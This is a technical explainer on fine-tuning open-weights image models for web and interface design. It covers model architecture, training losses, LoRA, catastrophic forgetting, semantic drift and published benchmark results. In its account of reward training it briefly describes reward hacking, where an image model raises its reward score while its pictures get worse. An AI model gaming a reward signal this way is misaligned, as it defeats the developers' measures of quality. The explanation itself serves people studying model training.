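# Post-training open-weights image models on a narrow domain such as web design, and what it does to their general abilities

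## What is an open-weights image model, and what does post-training change?

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Its abilities come from its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training on a very large collection of captioned images. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weights model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it and train it further.

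Many people train open-weights image models further. Hugging Face, a website for sharing such models, lists 146 small add-ons and 68 retrained versions on the page for Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image* alone. Any training after the first long round is called post-training. For example, a firm that wants web page designs might train a general model on a few thousand screenshots. The general model is then the base model, web pages are the domain, and each copy of the weights saved during training is a checkpoint. The model uses the same weights to draw portraits, maps and bowls of fruit, so training that changes them to improve web pages can also change how it draws everything else.

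Two model families from the Chinese company Alibaba are examples of open-weights image models in 2026. Qwen (2025), one of the company's model teams, released the first Qwen-Image in August 2025 with 20 billion parameters. Its open successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, came out in September 2026 and is much smaller, with 7 billion parameters in the part that generates the image, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). A faster Turbo version followed on 11 October, as Yang Liang (2026) reported in *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*. Qwen-Image-3.0 had already come out in July, but 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布图像生成模型Qwen-Image-3.0* (2026) described only online access, which doesn't let users retrain the model. The other family, Z-Image, has about 6 billion parameters, and the Z-Image Team's *Z-Image* (2025) describes its training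 in unusual detail, including the cost of about $628,000.

An open-weights model's licence may still restrict how people use it. Qwen-Image-2.1 has a research licence, and according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026), a company needs a separate licence from Alibaba to build a product on it. Some developers publish models already aimed at design work, such as Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design (TechNode, *Ant Group opens weights for Ming image model targeting design work*, 2026).

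### From noise to picture

An image model of this type has three parts. The text encoder is a language model that turns the prompt into lists of numbers representing its meaning. The image autoencoder is a pair of networks. One compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and the other expands a latent back into a picture. The denoising network generates the image, working only on latents. These parts can be distributed in separate files. For example, Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed copy of Qwen-Image-2.1, contains only the denoising network, so the user has to supply the other two parts.

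The model starts with a latent grid of random noise. The denoising network takes this grid, the encoded prompt and a number for the current noise level, and estimates which way to change the grid so that it looks more like a picture that fits the prompt. The program moves the grid a small step in that direction, then repeats the process. Tongyi-MAI recommends 28 to 50 steps for Z-Image. The broad composition tends to settle in the early steps, before the fine detail. After the last step, the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels.

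A random number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. The same weights, prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. A new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt, and the amount by which such pictures differ is the model's diversity. Seeds also help in comparing a base model with its retrained version, because if both run with the same prompt, settings and seed, any difference between the two pictures comes from the weights.

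The autoencoder matters more for web pages than for most subjects because its compression is likely to lose small lettering. The autoencoder in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shrinks each side of a picture 16-fold and keeps 64 numbers per cell, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels goes from about 3.1 million colour values to 262,144 numbers. The team tested how closely it could reproduce text-heavy images, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. It scored 32.8 decibels, compared with 36.6 for the autoencoder in the first Qwen-Image, which shrinks each side only 8-fold. Further training of the denoising network cannot restore strokes that the autoencoder is unable to reproduce.

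### The training loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is, and training consists of changing the weights to make it smaller. For an image model the developer takes a training picture, encodes it as a latent z, and encodes its caption as c. Then comes a grid of random noise, ε, of the same size as z, and a randomly chosen noise level t, which here runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean picture). The mixture zₜ = αₜz + σₜε is a partly spoiled picture, where αₜ and σₜ are fixed amounts that say how much picture and how much noise remain at level t. The network has to work out what the noise was:

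L(θ) = E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖²

θ stands for the weights of the denoising network, and f(zₜ, t, c; θ) is the network's estimate of the noise. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over the whole grid. E is the average over captioned training pictures, random draws of noise and noise levels.

Z-Image and many other recent models use a variant, flow matching, in which the mixture is simply zₜ = tz + (1 − t)ε and the network estimates the straight line from the noise to the picture:

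L(θ) = E ‖(z − ε) − u(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖²

The new symbol u is the network's estimate of that direction, or velocity. Anyone who knows zₜ can compute the direction from the noise, or the noise from the direction, so in practice the two losses differ mainly in how heavily they weight errors at different noise levels. (The Qwen team runs t the other way, from picture to noise, which flips the sign of the direction.) Many of the controlled experiments on the side effects of post-training used older models with the noise-prediction loss, but this difference alone is a poor reason to dismiss them.

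The expectation E matters most for those side effects because it averages the loss over only the current training set. During pretraining, that set covers a large part of what people photograph, draw and print. When a firm then trains only on web pages, the loss no longer measures whether the model can still draw a horse.

### Guidance

On its own, a network trained this way follows prompts rather loosely. Nearly all users therefore apply classifier-free guidance, a method that Ho and Salimans published in 2022. During training the developer blanks out the caption now and then (for one example in ten in the Qwen-Image-2.0 recipe), so that the network also learns to denoise without a prompt. At each drawing step the program then asks for two estimates, u(c) with the prompt and u(∅) without it, and exaggerates the difference:

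guided estimate = u(∅) + w [u(c) − u(∅)]

The user sets the guidance scale w; Tongyi-MAI suggests 3 to 5 for Z-Image. Higher values make images follow the prompt more closely and usually make them more alike. Guidance can also magnify the effects of post-training. When w is 4 and post-training has shifted the estimates with and without the prompt by the same amount, the guided estimate shifts by that amount too. If only the estimate with the prompt has shifted, the guided estimate shifts four times as far.

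### The stages of training

Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge. The Qwen team trained Qwen-Image-2.0 for 700,000 steps on small pictures, then for another 250,000 steps at higher resolutions with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one fifth as large. Z-Image's pretraining took 290,000 of the project's 314,000 hours of processor time, leaving about 24,000 for everything after it.

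Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of selected pictures. For Qwen-Image-2.0 it lasted about 10,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, which the team kept low to preserve what the model knew about the world. *Z-Image* describes the stage as a way to narrow the range of pictures that the model produces, moving it "from a diversity-maximizing regime to a quality-maximizing operating point". It also warns of catastrophic forgetting, especially of rare concepts. A model without the concept of squirrel fish, a Chinese dish, may draw a squirrel combined with a fish. The Z-Image team's main precaution was to keep rare concepts well represented in every training batch. Training on a single domain is usually supervised fine-tuning as well, but on a set of pictures that leaves out almost everything outside that domain.

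Preference or reward training uses judgements of pictures instead of target pictures. In its simplest form, the developer collects pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one better and one worse, and trains the model to make the better one more likely. The Z-Image team built such pairs for things that software can check, such as correct spelling and the number of objects. It then used a reward model, a separate network that scores pictures for realism, beauty and faithfulness to the prompt. The image model draws several pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the image model towards those that score above the group's average. A score can rise while the pictures get worse, which is known as reward hacking. The Qwen team used several reward models and kept adjusting their relative weights so that no single quality would dominate.

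Distillation makes a model faster by training a copy of it, the student, to produce in a few steps roughly what the original, the teacher, produces in many. Z-Image needs about 100 runs of the denoising network to make a good picture, because guidance doubles the number of runs per step. Its distilled version, Z-Image-Turbo, needs 8. The Qwen team cut Qwen-Image-2.0 from 40 steps to 4 runs and called the results visually comparable, based on side-by-side pictures. When the Z-Image team tried a standard distillation method, textures blurred and colours shifted, and the team had to rework the method to fix this. Tongyi-MAI still rates the diversity of the Turbo version "low", against "high" for the undistilled model, and recommends the undistilled model as the starting point for further training. Continued training of a distilled model on the ordinary denoising loss can also gradually undo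 the speed-up, because that loss does not reward a good picture after eight steps.

A base model has usually been through some post-training before a design firm downloads it. Its developer has already narrowed the range of images it produces and trained it to favor a certain aesthetic. In a distilled version, the developer has also reduced the variety of its outputs. Any assessment of what web design training changes should therefore compare the result with the exact checkpoint the firm started from.

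### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the denoising network, which has 6.15 billion weights in Z-Image. The text encoder and the autoencoder normally stay unchanged, although some recipes for older models retrain the text encoder too. Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because the usual training software stores about three more numbers for every weight it adjusts.

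Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper alternative and the one that most hobbyists use. A denoising network consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W, and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on top:

W′ = W + BA

A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix holds 9 million weights. At rank 16, B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, so each holds 48,000 numbers. Together they hold 96,000, about 1 percent as many as the original matrix. B starts out filled with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Removing BA after training restores the base model.

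Although A and B contain few numbers, their product BA is a full 3,000 by 3,000 table that can change all 9 million entries in W. The rank restricts the change to combinations of 16 patterns but doesn't limit its size. While the add-on is active, it can affect any picture the model draws, so training fewer numbers does not guarantee that the model keeps its older abilities.

### Forgetting and drift

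Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new data. Suppose a base model is prompted for three red apples and one green pear on a table, and draws exactly that. After a few thousand training steps on web pages, the same prompt and seed produce five apples, two of them green, and no pear. The model can still draw fruit, but it is worse at counting and at matching colours to objects.

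Semantic drift is a change in what the model draws for a particular word or concept, including failure to draw it recognisably. Many everyday words have their own meanings in web design. For example, given the prompt "a window with rain running down the glass", a model might draw a window in a house before post-training and a browser window containing a rainy photograph afterwards.

In appearance drift, the subject stays the same while colour, texture, composition or style changes. For example, a prompt for a fishing boat at dawn still produces one, but the sky has become a smooth gradient, the wood has lost its grain, and the boat sits to one side beside an empty area, as if to leave room for a headline.

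Appearance drift is sometimes intended. The Decoder reported that Qwen-Image-2512, an update of the first Qwen-Image, was meant to get rid of its predecessor's "plastic" look. A firm that trains a model on web pages also wants the model's web pages to look different afterwards, but it probably doesn't want unrelated images, such as pictures of boats, to change too.

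## How are image models specialised for web and graphic design?

An image model trained on web pages produces a picture of a page. Users can't click its buttons or select its text, and its layout doesn't adjust to fit a phone. A working website needs code, usually HTML for the content and CSS for the appearance, and language models now write much of it. Companies offer both kinds of model for web design, but they make different mistakes. For example, a language model can write a page whose menu doesn't open, while an image model can misspell the menu items.

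### From picture to working page

Ant Group, whose inclusionAI team develops Ming-Image-0.2-Design, combines image generation with code generation. The image model draws the screen, and Ling-3.2-flash, a language model that also accepts images, turns the drawing into an interactive page. Ling-3.2-flash is far bigger than the image model, with 560 billion parameters according to TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026). Faisal's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026) describes a companion tool, Ling UI Design, that converts a generated screen into front-end code, which runs in the visitor's browser.

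A language model can also write a page directly from a description. Having an image model draw the page first lets a designer compare several complete designs before anyone writes code, and gives the language model a specific design to copy.

Code can reproduce a blue button exactly but not a photograph of a chair, so someone has to cut the photograph out of the design image or get one elsewhere. Ant publishes a companion model that does the cutting by separating a flat design into transparent layers. With the latest version, inclusionAI's *Ming-Image-0.2-Design-Layer*, the user can give the coordinates of a box and get back the element inside it.

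The workflow affects which faults reach the finished site. The language model retypes the text, so it may correct a misspelt heading. But if the firm cuts its photographs out of the drawing, a hand with six fingers will appear on the site.

### What web design demands

Text in web designs has to be legible, and much of it is small. Body text on a website is commonly about 16 pixels high. In an autoencoder that shrinks each side 16-fold, like the one in Qwen-Image-2.0, each latent cell has to hold about two letters. Higher resolution helps because the same letter can then cover more cells. Ming-Image-0.2-Design generates images at 2,048 by 2,048 pixels by default and can produce a widescreen 2,560 by 1,440, according to Local Model Watch's *「Ming-Image-0.2-Design」画像生成モデル* (2026). The default has four times as many pixels as the 1,024 by 1,024 that inclusionAI recommends for faster work.

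Alignment matters more in web and graphic design than in most pictures. A three-pixel shift that nobody would notice in a tree looks like a mistake when it puts a paragraph out of line with its heading. A page also needs hierarchy, which means using size, colour and spacing to draw visitors to the headline before the small print.

The ordinary training loss reflects these priorities poorly. It adds up squared errors over the whole grid, so each part of the picture counts roughly in proportion to its area. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a line of small print 600 pixels wide and 16 high takes up 0.7 percent of the area. A model can get that line completely wrong and still have a low loss. This is probably one reason developers of design models add specially selected data and reward training.

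### Why a design model needs general abilities

Web pages contain photographs, portraits, product images, maps and illustrations, so a design model has to draw most of what a general model draws, only smaller and with text around it. If training on web pages damages those general abilities, the model's web pages will have faults too.

Web design requires image abilities well beyond layout. If training has weakened a model's grasp of a rare concept such as the Chinese dish squirrel fish, a restaurant that asks for a photograph of it on its home page may get a picture of a squirrel, even if the typography is perfect. A shop that sells one blue mug and two green ones needs a model that can count and match colours to objects. A window fitter needs windows made of glass, and a page introducing six employees needs six different faces. The uses that inclusionAI suggests for Ming-Image-0.2-Design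 also include product pictures with fine material textures and renderings of spaces with consistent light and shadow.

Training on web pages probably preserves these abilities to some extent, since screenshots are full of photographs. But the photographs are small. A product picture 300 pixels square fills about 7 percent of a 1,440 by 900 screen, so it contributes only about 7 percent of the terms in the loss. The range of subjects is also narrow, with many laptops and smiling office workers but few wild birds. And captions for screenshots often don't describe what the photographs show. If a caption describes a picture of a heron only as "photo on the left", training on it does nothing to help the model keep associating the word "heron" with the bird.

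Lost concepts would matter much less if a firm used the design model only for layouts, with grey boxes where the pictures go, and generated the pictures with the unchanged base model. But this loses part of the benefit of drawing the page first, because designers choose pictures and layout together. They might match a headline to the colour of the sky behind it, or crop a portrait so that the person faces the text.

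### The steps of specialisation

The developer first chooses a checkpoint, preferably an undistilled one, because its outputs are usually more varied. If speed matters, the developer can distil the model after training it for design.

Some model families offer several starting points for further training. For its U1 model, SenseNova (2026), a model team at the Chinese company SenseTime, published a checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning, a final checkpoint, and a version that generates images in eight steps. The team built its infographic model on the final checkpoint rather than the eight-step version. Starting from the earlier checkpoint would leave less finished behaviour for the new training to disrupt, but the developer would lose the later improvements.

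Next the developer needs pictures of web pages. These are easy to collect, because a browser can automatically open pages and save a screenshot of each. Many existing datasets pair screenshots with code, because researchers built them for language models that write web pages. Other datasets come from design files, such as those made in Figma, a program for designing interfaces. These files can record the position, font and layer of every element. The image model trains only on the flattened picture, but the developer can use the records to write accurate captions.

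Long web pages are hard to turn into training images. Suppose a page is 1,440 pixels wide and 7,200 high. If the developer shrinks it to a height of 2,048 pixels, 16-pixel text ends up less than 5 pixels high, and the model learns to draw grey squiggles where paragraphs should be. Cutting the page into screen-sized pieces keeps the text readable, but then no single example shows the layout of the whole page.

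The captions determine what users can later control. For Pixelship's *Pixeled*, a preview of a model for a design tool, each caption contains a general description, a list of exact colour codes and an entry for every object, with its size and position on a 16 by 16 grid. The positions are only approximate, because the model receives them as text and no separate program places the objects. Few users would write such a prompt by hand, so Pixelship's software writes one from an ordinary request. For Ming-Image-0.2-Design, inclusionAI likewise recommends structured prompts and suggests language models that can write them.

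A special prompt format makes it harder to compare the new model with its base. Pixelship warns that changes to the prompt's structure may affect results. If a plain prompt gives a worse picture after training, the model may have lost an ability, or it may only have come to depend on the new format.

The developer then filters the pictures. Some screenshots have a cookie notice across the middle or empty spaces where images failed to load, and thousands may use the same template. Software can remove many of these, check whether the text is readable, and score how attractive a page looks. But the highest-scoring pages may resemble one another, so filtering for attractiveness can teach the model that one look as its default.

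Training may be a single LoRA run, as with Pixeled, or have several stages. SenseNova used three for its infographic model, according to BestHub's *SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT-Infographic*. The team first trained the model for a long time on high-quality infographics to teach it their structure and dense text. Since U1 also answers questions about pictures, the team then adjusted the mix of image generation and question answering during supervised fine-tuning so that neither would suffer. Finally, it used reward training to penalise common faults such as black backgrounds.

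The last step is evaluation. IGenBench, a test for infographics, breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bar has the right value. It scores a model by the share of questions its images pass and, more strictly, by the share of images that pass every question. Tests like this measure gains in the domain. To find losses elsewhere, the developer has to run general tests on both the starting checkpoint and the finished model.

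### Ming-Image-Design

Ant Group released the weights of Ming-Image-0.1-Design in September 2026. Yicai's *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ming-Image-0.1-Design系列* (2026) listed interfaces, infographics and posters among its uses. Version 0.2 followed on 25 November. According to TechNode, the developers say it handles complex composition, lighting and lettering better.

Both versions have 6 billion parameters, but for version 0.2 this figure covers only the denoising network. The download also includes a multimodal language model whose files take up 34 gigabytes, which at two bytes per parameter is about 17 billion more parameters. This helps to explain why inclusionAI tested the model on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

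Local Model Watch describes the architecture, settings and files of version 0.2 but names no general base model, and neither does Yicai for version 0.1. Ant may have trained the network from scratch or started from an existing model, so there is no good basis for calling this specialised design model a fine-tune. One small hint about its origin is the size of the denoising network. Its files total 12.31 gigabytes, which at two bytes per weight gives about 6.15 billion weights, the same figure as for Z-Image. The two networks could share a design without sharing trained weights, but both are open, so anyone can compare the weights directly.

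The recommended settings for Ming-Image, 12 steps and a guidance scale of w = 1, suggest that inclusionAI distilled the model. At that scale the guidance formula reduces to u(c), so each step needs only one run of the network and each picture needs 12, far fewer than with the undistilled Z-Image. A firm training Ming-Image further on its own web pages may therefore be starting from a distilled checkpoint.

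The model's most prominent result is a ranking. By inclusionAI's account, on 25 November it was first among open-weights models on the general text-to-image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. People compare two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one, and the leaderboard turns their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Faisal gives a rating of 1,095 from 4,936 comparisons, which put the model 24th overall, about 169 points behind the best closed model. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points behind has this chance of winning a comparison:

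P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For d = 169, P is about 27 percent.

A high rank doesn't show what the design training changed. Suppose a design model ranks first on a leaderboard with a rating of 1,095, and its general base model was never listed. The training made the model worse overall if the base would have rated 1,120, but clearly better if the base would have rated 1,020.

The overall rating also combines very different subjects. In 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Top 3 AI Models for UI/UX Design* listed interface design alongside portraits, landscapes and typography, so better typography could outweigh worse portraits. Local Model Watch notes that inclusionAI has published no detailed benchmark figures for version 0.2, so there are no general results from before and after the design training either.

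### CAI-Image and Pixeled

Character.ai, a platform where people create fictional characters and chat with them, post-trained Qwen-Image to make a family of models called CAI-Image (*Post-training image models for fandom*, 2026). It trained for a wide range of styles, scenes with several characters, camera control and comics. The camera training covers 245 positions, combining five distances, seven horizontal angles and seven vertical angles.

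Comic pages are the closest of these to web design, since they combine a layout with text and pictures. Character.ai calls them the hardest case because a single page needs all the other abilities, and it trained a separate model for manga pages. Web pages are hard for the same reason. A separate model keeps the manga training from changing pictures elsewhere in the app, although the company doesn't give this as its reason.

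Character.ai shows side-by-side pictures from its models and leading open and closed ones. It gives no general scores for Qwen-Image before the training and CAI-Image after it. These would be especially useful because the company changed a well-known base model and trained it for several abilities at once.

Pixeled is a much smaller project, a LoRA for the open-weights model FLUX.2-dev. Pixelship is using the current preview to test website generation, among other things. The training set contains websites and interface screenshots as well as realistic pictures, comics and magazines, so that the model learns the caption format across many kinds of image.

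Pixelship recommends running the LoRA at half strength, which changes the weights to W + 0.5BA, to preserve more of the base model's visual abilities, but gives no benchmark scores for half or full strength. The preview can produce gibberish in very long paragraphs, which is a serious limitation for web pages.

### One case with general results

Among these developers, only SenseNova published general scores for both its base model and its infographic model. Like web pages, infographics require a model to render dense text and align many elements. Qianlong's *SenseNova U1信息图增强版V2来了！小字更清晰、排版质感向专业设计师看齐* (2026) adds results for a second version. For that version, SenseNova added better real and synthetic examples and changed the balance between infographics and other data. It then used preference training to improve how the images look, and adjusted the rewards to prevent unwanted dark backgrounds.

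In the table below, BizGenEval and IGenBench measure design work, and OneIG is the general test. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | Base U1 | Infographic, May 2026 | Infographic V2, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BizGenEval, hard | 39.8 | 46.6 | 50.3 |
| BizGenEval, easy | 61.1 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| IGenBench, questions passed | 51.3 | 69.5 | 71.4 |
| IGenBench, whole pictures passed | 4.2 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
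| OneIG, English | 54.5 | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| OneIG, Chinese | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.5 |

The design scores rose a good deal, while the general ones hardly changed. From the base model to V2, the OneIG score rose 0.9 points in English and fell 0.3 in Chinese. For comparison, SenseNova lists a fall of 3.3 points in Chinese between the first Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, a general update.

This is encouraging for firms that want a web design model, but SenseNova mixed infographics with other data, so a firm that trains only on screenshots may not get the same result. U1's gains in small text may also be harder to repeat with Qwen-Image and Z-Image, which, unlike U1, have a separate autoencoder.

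OneIG can also miss large differences between models. Z-Image and the base U1 score 54.6 and 54.5 on it in English, but 8.2 and 39.8 on the hard set of BizGenEval, which tests design work. A steady OneIG score therefore can't rule out that U1 lost some particular ability, such as drawing a rare animal or a convincing hand.

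## Why does training on one domain change images of everything else?

Training on web pages changes pictures of horses because the model draws both with the same weights. In each training step, the program measures the error on a few screenshots, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes all these changes at once. The loss covers only web pages, so it still goes down if a change improves them but makes horses worse, and the next step starts from the new weights.

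Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't account for images outside the new domain, such as pictures of horses. A developer can account for them by mixing general pictures into the training data, a practice called replay, or by adding a penalty for moving away from the base model. Language models have the same problem. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how updates that fit new data can overwrite weights used for earlier tasks, so that a language model loses general knowledge and reasoning skills after training on a narrow dataset.

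### A model with two weights

The smallest version of the problem has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and an output w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the base weights are (1, 1). The input (1, 0) stands for a web page prompt. Its output is 1, but the firm wants 2. The input (0.6, 0.8) stands for a prompt about a horse, and its output, 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, is already correct.

The firm trains on the web page alone, so the loss is (w₁ − 2)². The second weight doesn't appear in the loss, so gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between w₁ and 2, so w₁ goes from 1 to 1.2, then to 1.36, and eventually to 2. The final weights are (2, 1). The web page output is now correct, but the horse output has moved to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

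The horse output changed because the horse input overlaps with the web page input. Their dot product is 0.6, so each increase of 1 in the web page output raises the horse output by 0.6. An input of (0, 1) would have no overlap, so its output would stay the same. In a real network, the overlap depends on how similarly the network's estimates for two pictures respond to changes in the weights, which is hard to predict from the prompts.

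This damage was avoidable. The weights (2, 0.25) also give 2 for the web page, and they give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.4 for the horse. But the web page loss is zero at both (2, 1) and (2, 0.25), so it doesn't favor either, and gradient descent stops at (2, 1), the solution nearest to where it started. If the firm had trained on both examples, it would have reached (2, 0.25).

The example is much simpler than a real image model. With only two weights, a second general input can make a perfect solution impossible. The input (0.8, 0.6) also gives 1.4 at the start, but it gives 1.75 with the weights (2, 0.25), and no pair of weights satisfies all three requirements. A network with billions of weights can satisfy far more requirements at once, though nobody can be sure in advance that it can satisfy all of them. Real networks are also nonlinear, so the overlap between two prompts changes during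 training. They run many times for each picture, and later steps may correct an early error or add to it. Finally, there is no single correct picture of a horse, so some changes to the model's picture are harmless, and some may be improvements.

### How words pick up the look of the domain

Captions connect words with pictures, and post-training can change those connections. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) taught image models to draw one particular dog, backpack or vase from three to five photographs. The captions were phrases such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of letters with little meaning of its own. Afterwards a user could ask for "a [V] dog" on a beach and get that dog, but the model also slowly forgot how to draw other dogs. They called this language drift, a term from research on language models.

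The loss compares the network's estimate for the whole caption with the photograph. It does not assign the dog's brown fur to [V] rather than to the class word "dog", so training shifts the model's response to both. *SingleInsert* (2023) similarly explains that the class word's meaning shifts towards the training picture. Drift increased when Ruiz and colleagues left the class word out of the captions or used a wrong one.

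To measure drift, Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen, a Google model, on 15 subjects. They then asked it for ordinary members of each subject's class, such as other dogs when the subject was a dog. They compared these images with photographs of the subject, using a network that gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers. The average similarity was 0.664 after plain fine-tuning and 0.493 when the training also included pictures of ordinary class members drawn by the unchanged model. So plain fine-tuning had made ordinary dogs look more like the training dog. They give no score for Imagen before training, so it is unclear how much drift remained at 0.493.

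Web page captions could cause the same problem on a larger scale. If thousands of captions contain "clean" and "modern", and most of the pages are white with rounded buttons, the model may learn to associate those words with white backgrounds and rounded corners. A prompt for "a modern kitchen with clean lines" might then produce a kitchen that looks like part of a shop's home page. Captions that name the page type, colours and layout give the model other words to associate with those features. They are less likely to help with a feature that nearly every training picture shares, because adding that feature lowers the loss whatever the caption contains.

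*DriftScope* (Laria, 2026) offers a way to find the affected words by comparing a model's attention maps from before and after training. These maps show where in the picture each word has influence.

### Forgetting at different noise levels

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued in *Diffusion Tuning* that fine-tuning affects the early drawing steps, which settle the composition, differently from the later ones, which refine details. They fine-tuned DiT-XL/2, a model that draws a picture from a category label instead of a written prompt, on a new set of pictures. Then they had the fine-tuned model begin each picture and the original model finish it.

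When the original model took over for the last 10 percent of the denoising steps, the pictures were as good as the fine-tuned model's, or slightly better. Fine-tuning had apparently damaged some ability to draw fine detail that the new domain also needed. The pictures got worse as the original model took over more of the steps, because it was then shaping objects as it had learned to from its old training set. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern the chain of forgetting, in which the more noise there is, the more of its old knowledge the model must lose to fit a new domain.

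Their theory concerns an ideal network, one that makes the loss as small as possible on a finite set of training latents z₁, z₂, and so on. Given a noisy grid y, made from one of these latents with α parts picture and σ parts noise, the network's best estimate of the clean latent is a weighted average:

F(y) = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − αzᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Each pᵢ is the probability that the noisy grid came from picture i. When there is almost no noise, σ is close to 0 and the nearest training picture gets nearly all the weight. When there is only noise, α is 0, every picture gets the same weight, and the estimate is the average of the training set.

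At low noise, the best estimate is very close to the input, and a model pretrained on a large, varied dataset can produce it for almost any subject. At high noise, the best estimate depends on the training set as a whole. The average web page might be a pale rectangle with a darker strip across the top, unlike the average photograph, so a model moving from photographs to web pages has to change its high-noise estimates a lot.

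The proof covers only the two extremes, and an ideal network of this kind would only reproduce its training pictures. The proof also leaves out the prompt. With a prompt, the average would include only the pictures that fit it, but a set of web pages may contain none that fit "a fishing boat at dawn". The theory doesn't predict what the model draws in that case.

The remedy, Diff-Tuning, uses different pictures at different noise levels. Zhong and colleagues first had the base model generate 200,000 pictures. For each training example they then chose a noise level s at random, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise (the reverse of t in the earlier formulas). With probability s they used a picture from the new domain, and otherwise one of the generated pictures. On average the loss is

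L(θ) = E [s · ℓ_new(s) + (1 − s) · ℓ_old(s)]

where ℓ_new(s) and ℓ_old(s) are the errors on new and generated pictures at noise level s. At s = 0.9, nine examples in ten come from the new domain. At s = 0.1, only one in ten does.

The method was tested on eight datasets, including food, birds, cars and paintings. Results were scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a group of generated pictures with a group of real ones; lower is better. The average FID was 14.06 with ordinary fine-tuning and 11.08 with the method. The improvement per dataset averaged 24.6 percent, ranging from 0.6 percent on a set of everyday objects to 44.6 percent on food. On pictures of fungi, either half of the method alone cut the FID from 15.29 to about 14.3, and the two together cut it to 13.64.

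These scores show that the model got better at drawing food and birds, but not whether it could still draw its old categories, because the real pictures in the comparison all came from the new domain. Diff-Tuning deliberately lets the model lose old knowledge at high noise, where composition takes shape. A model tuned this way on web pages might still draw the wood grain of fishing boats but place the boats to one side, leaving empty space where a web page would have a headline.

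Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *T-LoRA*. They used LoRA to train SDXL, an older open-weights model, on a single photograph of an object, limiting each run to one range of noise levels. When trained on the noisiest fifth of the range, the model quickly memorised the object's position and background and then followed prompts poorly. When trained on the less noisy half, it followed prompts best but failed to reproduce the object. T-LoRA therefore trains at all noise levels but uses only about half of the LoRA's rank when the noise is greatest.

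The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement. High-noise training on thousands of pictures can teach a model the range of compositions in a domain, but a single picture can teach it only one. A few thousand varied screenshots resemble the datasets in *Diffusion Tuning*, but a set in which most screenshots use the same template is closer to the single photograph.

### Damage to guidance

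Post-training can also damage both estimates that guidance combines, u(c) with the prompt and u(∅) without it. *Image is All You Need to Empower Large-scale Diffusion Models* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, another older open-weights model, on 70,000 photographs of faces. The faces became more realistic, but adding "wearing hat" to the prompt gradually stopped producing hats.

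Cao and colleagues call this "guidance catastrophic forgetting". They had used the same short caption for every face, so nothing in the training preserved the model's response to words like "hat". The model's estimate without a prompt also changed, from reflecting pictures of all kinds to reflecting the new training set.

Their solution leaves the base model unchanged and trains a separate copy on the domain. The copy takes no text at all. At each drawing step the program combines three estimates:

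guided estimate = u(∅) + w_d [d − u(∅)] + w_c [u(c) − u(∅)]

The base model produces u(∅) and u(c), and the domain copy produces d. The weight w_d sets how strongly the picture moves towards the domain, and w_c sets how strongly it moves towards the prompt. If the prompt is "a man wearing glasses", the domain copy contributes a realistic face and the base model contributes the man and the glasses.

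Cao and colleagues trained copies for faces, animals and porcelain. To test how well text controlled the images, they generated 100 faces for each of ten prompts, such as "wearing glasses", and used software to check whether the requested feature was there. The table gives the results.

| Method | FID, lower is better | Share of pictures with the requested feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textual inversion | 70.62 | 0.97 |
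| LoRA | 23.76 | 0.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.37 | 0.24 |
| Cao and colleagues | 6.57 | 0.89 |

Textual inversion trains only the numbers that stand for a new word and leaves the model's weights alone. It kept the most control over features but produced the least realistic faces. Full fine-tuning produced much better faces but lost most of the control. When Cao and colleagues steered the models with outlines instead of words, the models followed them about equally well whichever method had been used, so the damage was mainly to the models' use of text.

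A design firm would probably lose less control than the 0.24 for full fine-tuning suggests, because detailed captions help a model learn to distinguish requests, at least for the words in those captions. The ten prompts were also all for faces, so the test didn't measure the effect on other images.

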